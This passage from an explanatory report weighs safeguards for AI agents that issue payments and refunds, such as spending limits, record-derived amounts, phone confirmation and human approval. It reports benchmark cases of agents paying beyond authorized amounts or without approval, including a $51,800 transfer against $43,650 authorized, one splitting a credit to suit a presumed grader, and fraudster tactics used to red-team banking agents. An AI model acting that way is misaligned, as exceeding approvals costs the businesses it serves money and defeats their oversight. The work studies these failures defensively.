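The 98 percent is an average, and the model's chance of being right on a particular request is almost always higher or lower. The company should let the model pay routine refunds and keep it away from unusual ones, but it can't tell them apart from the average alone. It could sort requests by facts that software can read, such as a new bank account or a large amount, and measure accuracy within each group. That takes a lot of data, because to be 95 percent confident that a group meets the 99 percent threshold, the company would need about 300 approvals in a row without an error.

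Even a careful measurement on past customers' requests doesn't predict how often an attacker will succeed, because the attacker chooses which request to make. If 18 percent of attempts at an unusual request succeed, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has an 86 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then repeat whatever worked, so a weakness that affects one ordinary request in 10,000 could account for most of the money lost.

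In *FraudBench*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested banking agents against callers who behave this way. A model played the fraudster in 107 scenarios and changed tactics when an attempt failed. In one type of attack, the caller lets slip that the money in an account is somebody else's payroll, then asks for a transfer between two accounts with the same owner. The bank would normally allow such a transfer, but the agent should refuse it because of what the caller said.

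The four agents handled between 49.5 and 64.5 percent of the attacks safely. They did worst against money mules, who move stolen money through their own accounts, and handled only one or two of those nine scenarios safely. Gemini 3.6 Flash handled 64.5 percent of attacks safely when the search tool supplied the relevant policies, and 51.0 percent when the agent had to find them itself.

These results are preliminary. Pai and Xian ran each scenario once, and a small model judged the conversations. An agent could fail even if it blocked the payment, by giving the wrong reason, so money would have moved less often than the agents failed. Only 21 scenarios had particular policies attached, so chance may explain part of the drop from 64.5 to 51.0 percent. The test had no honest customers, so an agent that refused everyone might have scored well.

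### Spending limits

A spending limit reduces L, and the formula shows where to set it. Suppose a person can review a request for a cost h and catches every error. Reviewing is then worth cB − h, and paying at once is worth cB − (1 − c)L. Paying at once is better when

L ≤ h / (1 − c)

If a review costs $15 and 97 percent of the model's approvals are right, reviewing saves more than it costs only for payments or refunds above $500. At 98 percent, the limit is $750. If the reviewer would miss half of the errors, both limits double because reviewing saves half as much.

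Payments above a limit have to be reviewed, which delays them. None of the benchmarks here tested a limit, but Rupawalla's results show how one could help and how it could fail. In five of eight attempts at one task, Claude Opus 5.5 paid two suppliers a total of $21,320 more than the authorized installments. A limit equal to each authorized installment would have blocked those payments. In a trial run of another task, Gemini split a $204 credit into payments of $121 and $83 because it assumed that the grader expected two deposits. The split was harmless there, but both payments would have passed a limit of $150 per payment. A limit therefore has to cover the total per customer and per day, and the payment software has to enforce it.

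### Amounts and account numbers from records

The payment software can also reject any amount or account number that the model generates. The model would only pick an order or a supplier, and the software would copy the details from the stored record. This rules out invented digits and keeps text on a planted page from changing the destination, as long as the page can't alter the record.

The model can still pick the wrong record. *OfficePrism* (2026) analyzed the failures of the best system in a test of 420 office tasks. Among the failures that involved database changes, the agent used a wrong record or value in 60 percent and never made the change in 28 percent. A typical mistake was choosing the wrong one of two records with similar names. The software should therefore require a unique identifier, such as an order number, and check that the order belongs to the customer who is asking.

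An agent can also make a wrong payment from correct figures, as when agents charged fees twice. In another of Rupawalla's tasks, the agent had to divide $40,000 among three business partners. In 15 of 32 attempts, the total was right, but one partner received $165 too much and the other two received too little. Comparing totals would not have revealed this, so the software has to calculate what each person should receive. The main drawback is the work of keeping records complete and writing such calculations for every type of payment, and a supplier with no record has to wait until someone creates one.

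### Confirmation through a second channel

Before sending money to a new account, a company can confirm the request by calling the number already on file. A criminal who controls only the chat or the email account then can't complete the payment. The evidence for such checks is limited mostly to single cases, such as the traveler whose card company blocked a charge, and no benchmark here measured how much fraud they prevent.

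The attacks that Pai and Xian tested suggest two limits to confirming payments by phone. A criminal may persuade the agent to change the phone number on file, so the company should delay payments after any such change. A fraudster may also deceive a genuine customer into confirming a payment. The agents handled only two to five of nine such scams safely, and a call to the customer would probably not have stopped the rest. Each confirmation also takes staff time and delays honest customers, who may not answer the phone.

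### Human approval

Approval by a person works only if the payment can't go ahead without it. In nine of Rupawalla's tasks, the agent needed an employee's approval for an exact amount. Of the 255 attempts in which an agent took the action, 31 had no prior approval, and in another ten the amount differed from the one approved. In one case, Gemini read that a revised request was still pending, then transferred $51,800 when the employee had authorized only $43,650. Grok 4.7 made no such errors in 67 attempts, but the instruction to wait for approval did not reliably prevent them across models.

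The payment system should instead compare each payment with a stored approval for the same recipient and amount. This check will sometimes block a correct payment. In one task, GPT-6.1 Sol paid off a loan with the correct amount, but the approval was for $20.47 more. The check would have stopped that payment until somebody approved the new amount.

The person approving also has to look closely. When one agent moved $10,105.91 without asking how the customer wanted to divide it, the simulated employee later told it to leave things as they were. Rupawalla treats this as a flaw in the simulation, but real people also defer to software. In an earlier experiment, radiologists deferred to software when its suggestions were wrong.

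Reviewing every request is expensive. In the example with 1,000 refunds, if each review cost $15 and the reviewer caught every error, reviewing them all would turn the $50,000 loss into a gain of $34,000. Reviewing only the 100 unusual requests would raise the gain to $37,600, because the errors among the 900 routine requests cost less than reviewing them.

### Small refunds that can be reversed

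The same arithmetic supports automation when little is at stake. Suppose the refund is a $40 store credit, and a correct approval still gains the company $50. Even if the company could never recover a wrongly issued credit, approval would be worthwhile whenever the probability that it is correct exceeds 40/90, or 44 percent. At 97 percent accuracy, errors would cost an average of $1.20 per approval, far less than a $15 review. The loss is smaller if the company can cancel unused credits.

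The risk comes from repeated claims, because 200 false claims for a $40 credit add up to $8,000. A company can pay such credits automatically if it caps the daily total, watches for sudden increases in one type of claim and has a person review the model's refusals. Without that review, wrongful refusals could go unnoticed, because a customer wrongly refused $40 is less likely to complain than one wrongly refused $4,950.
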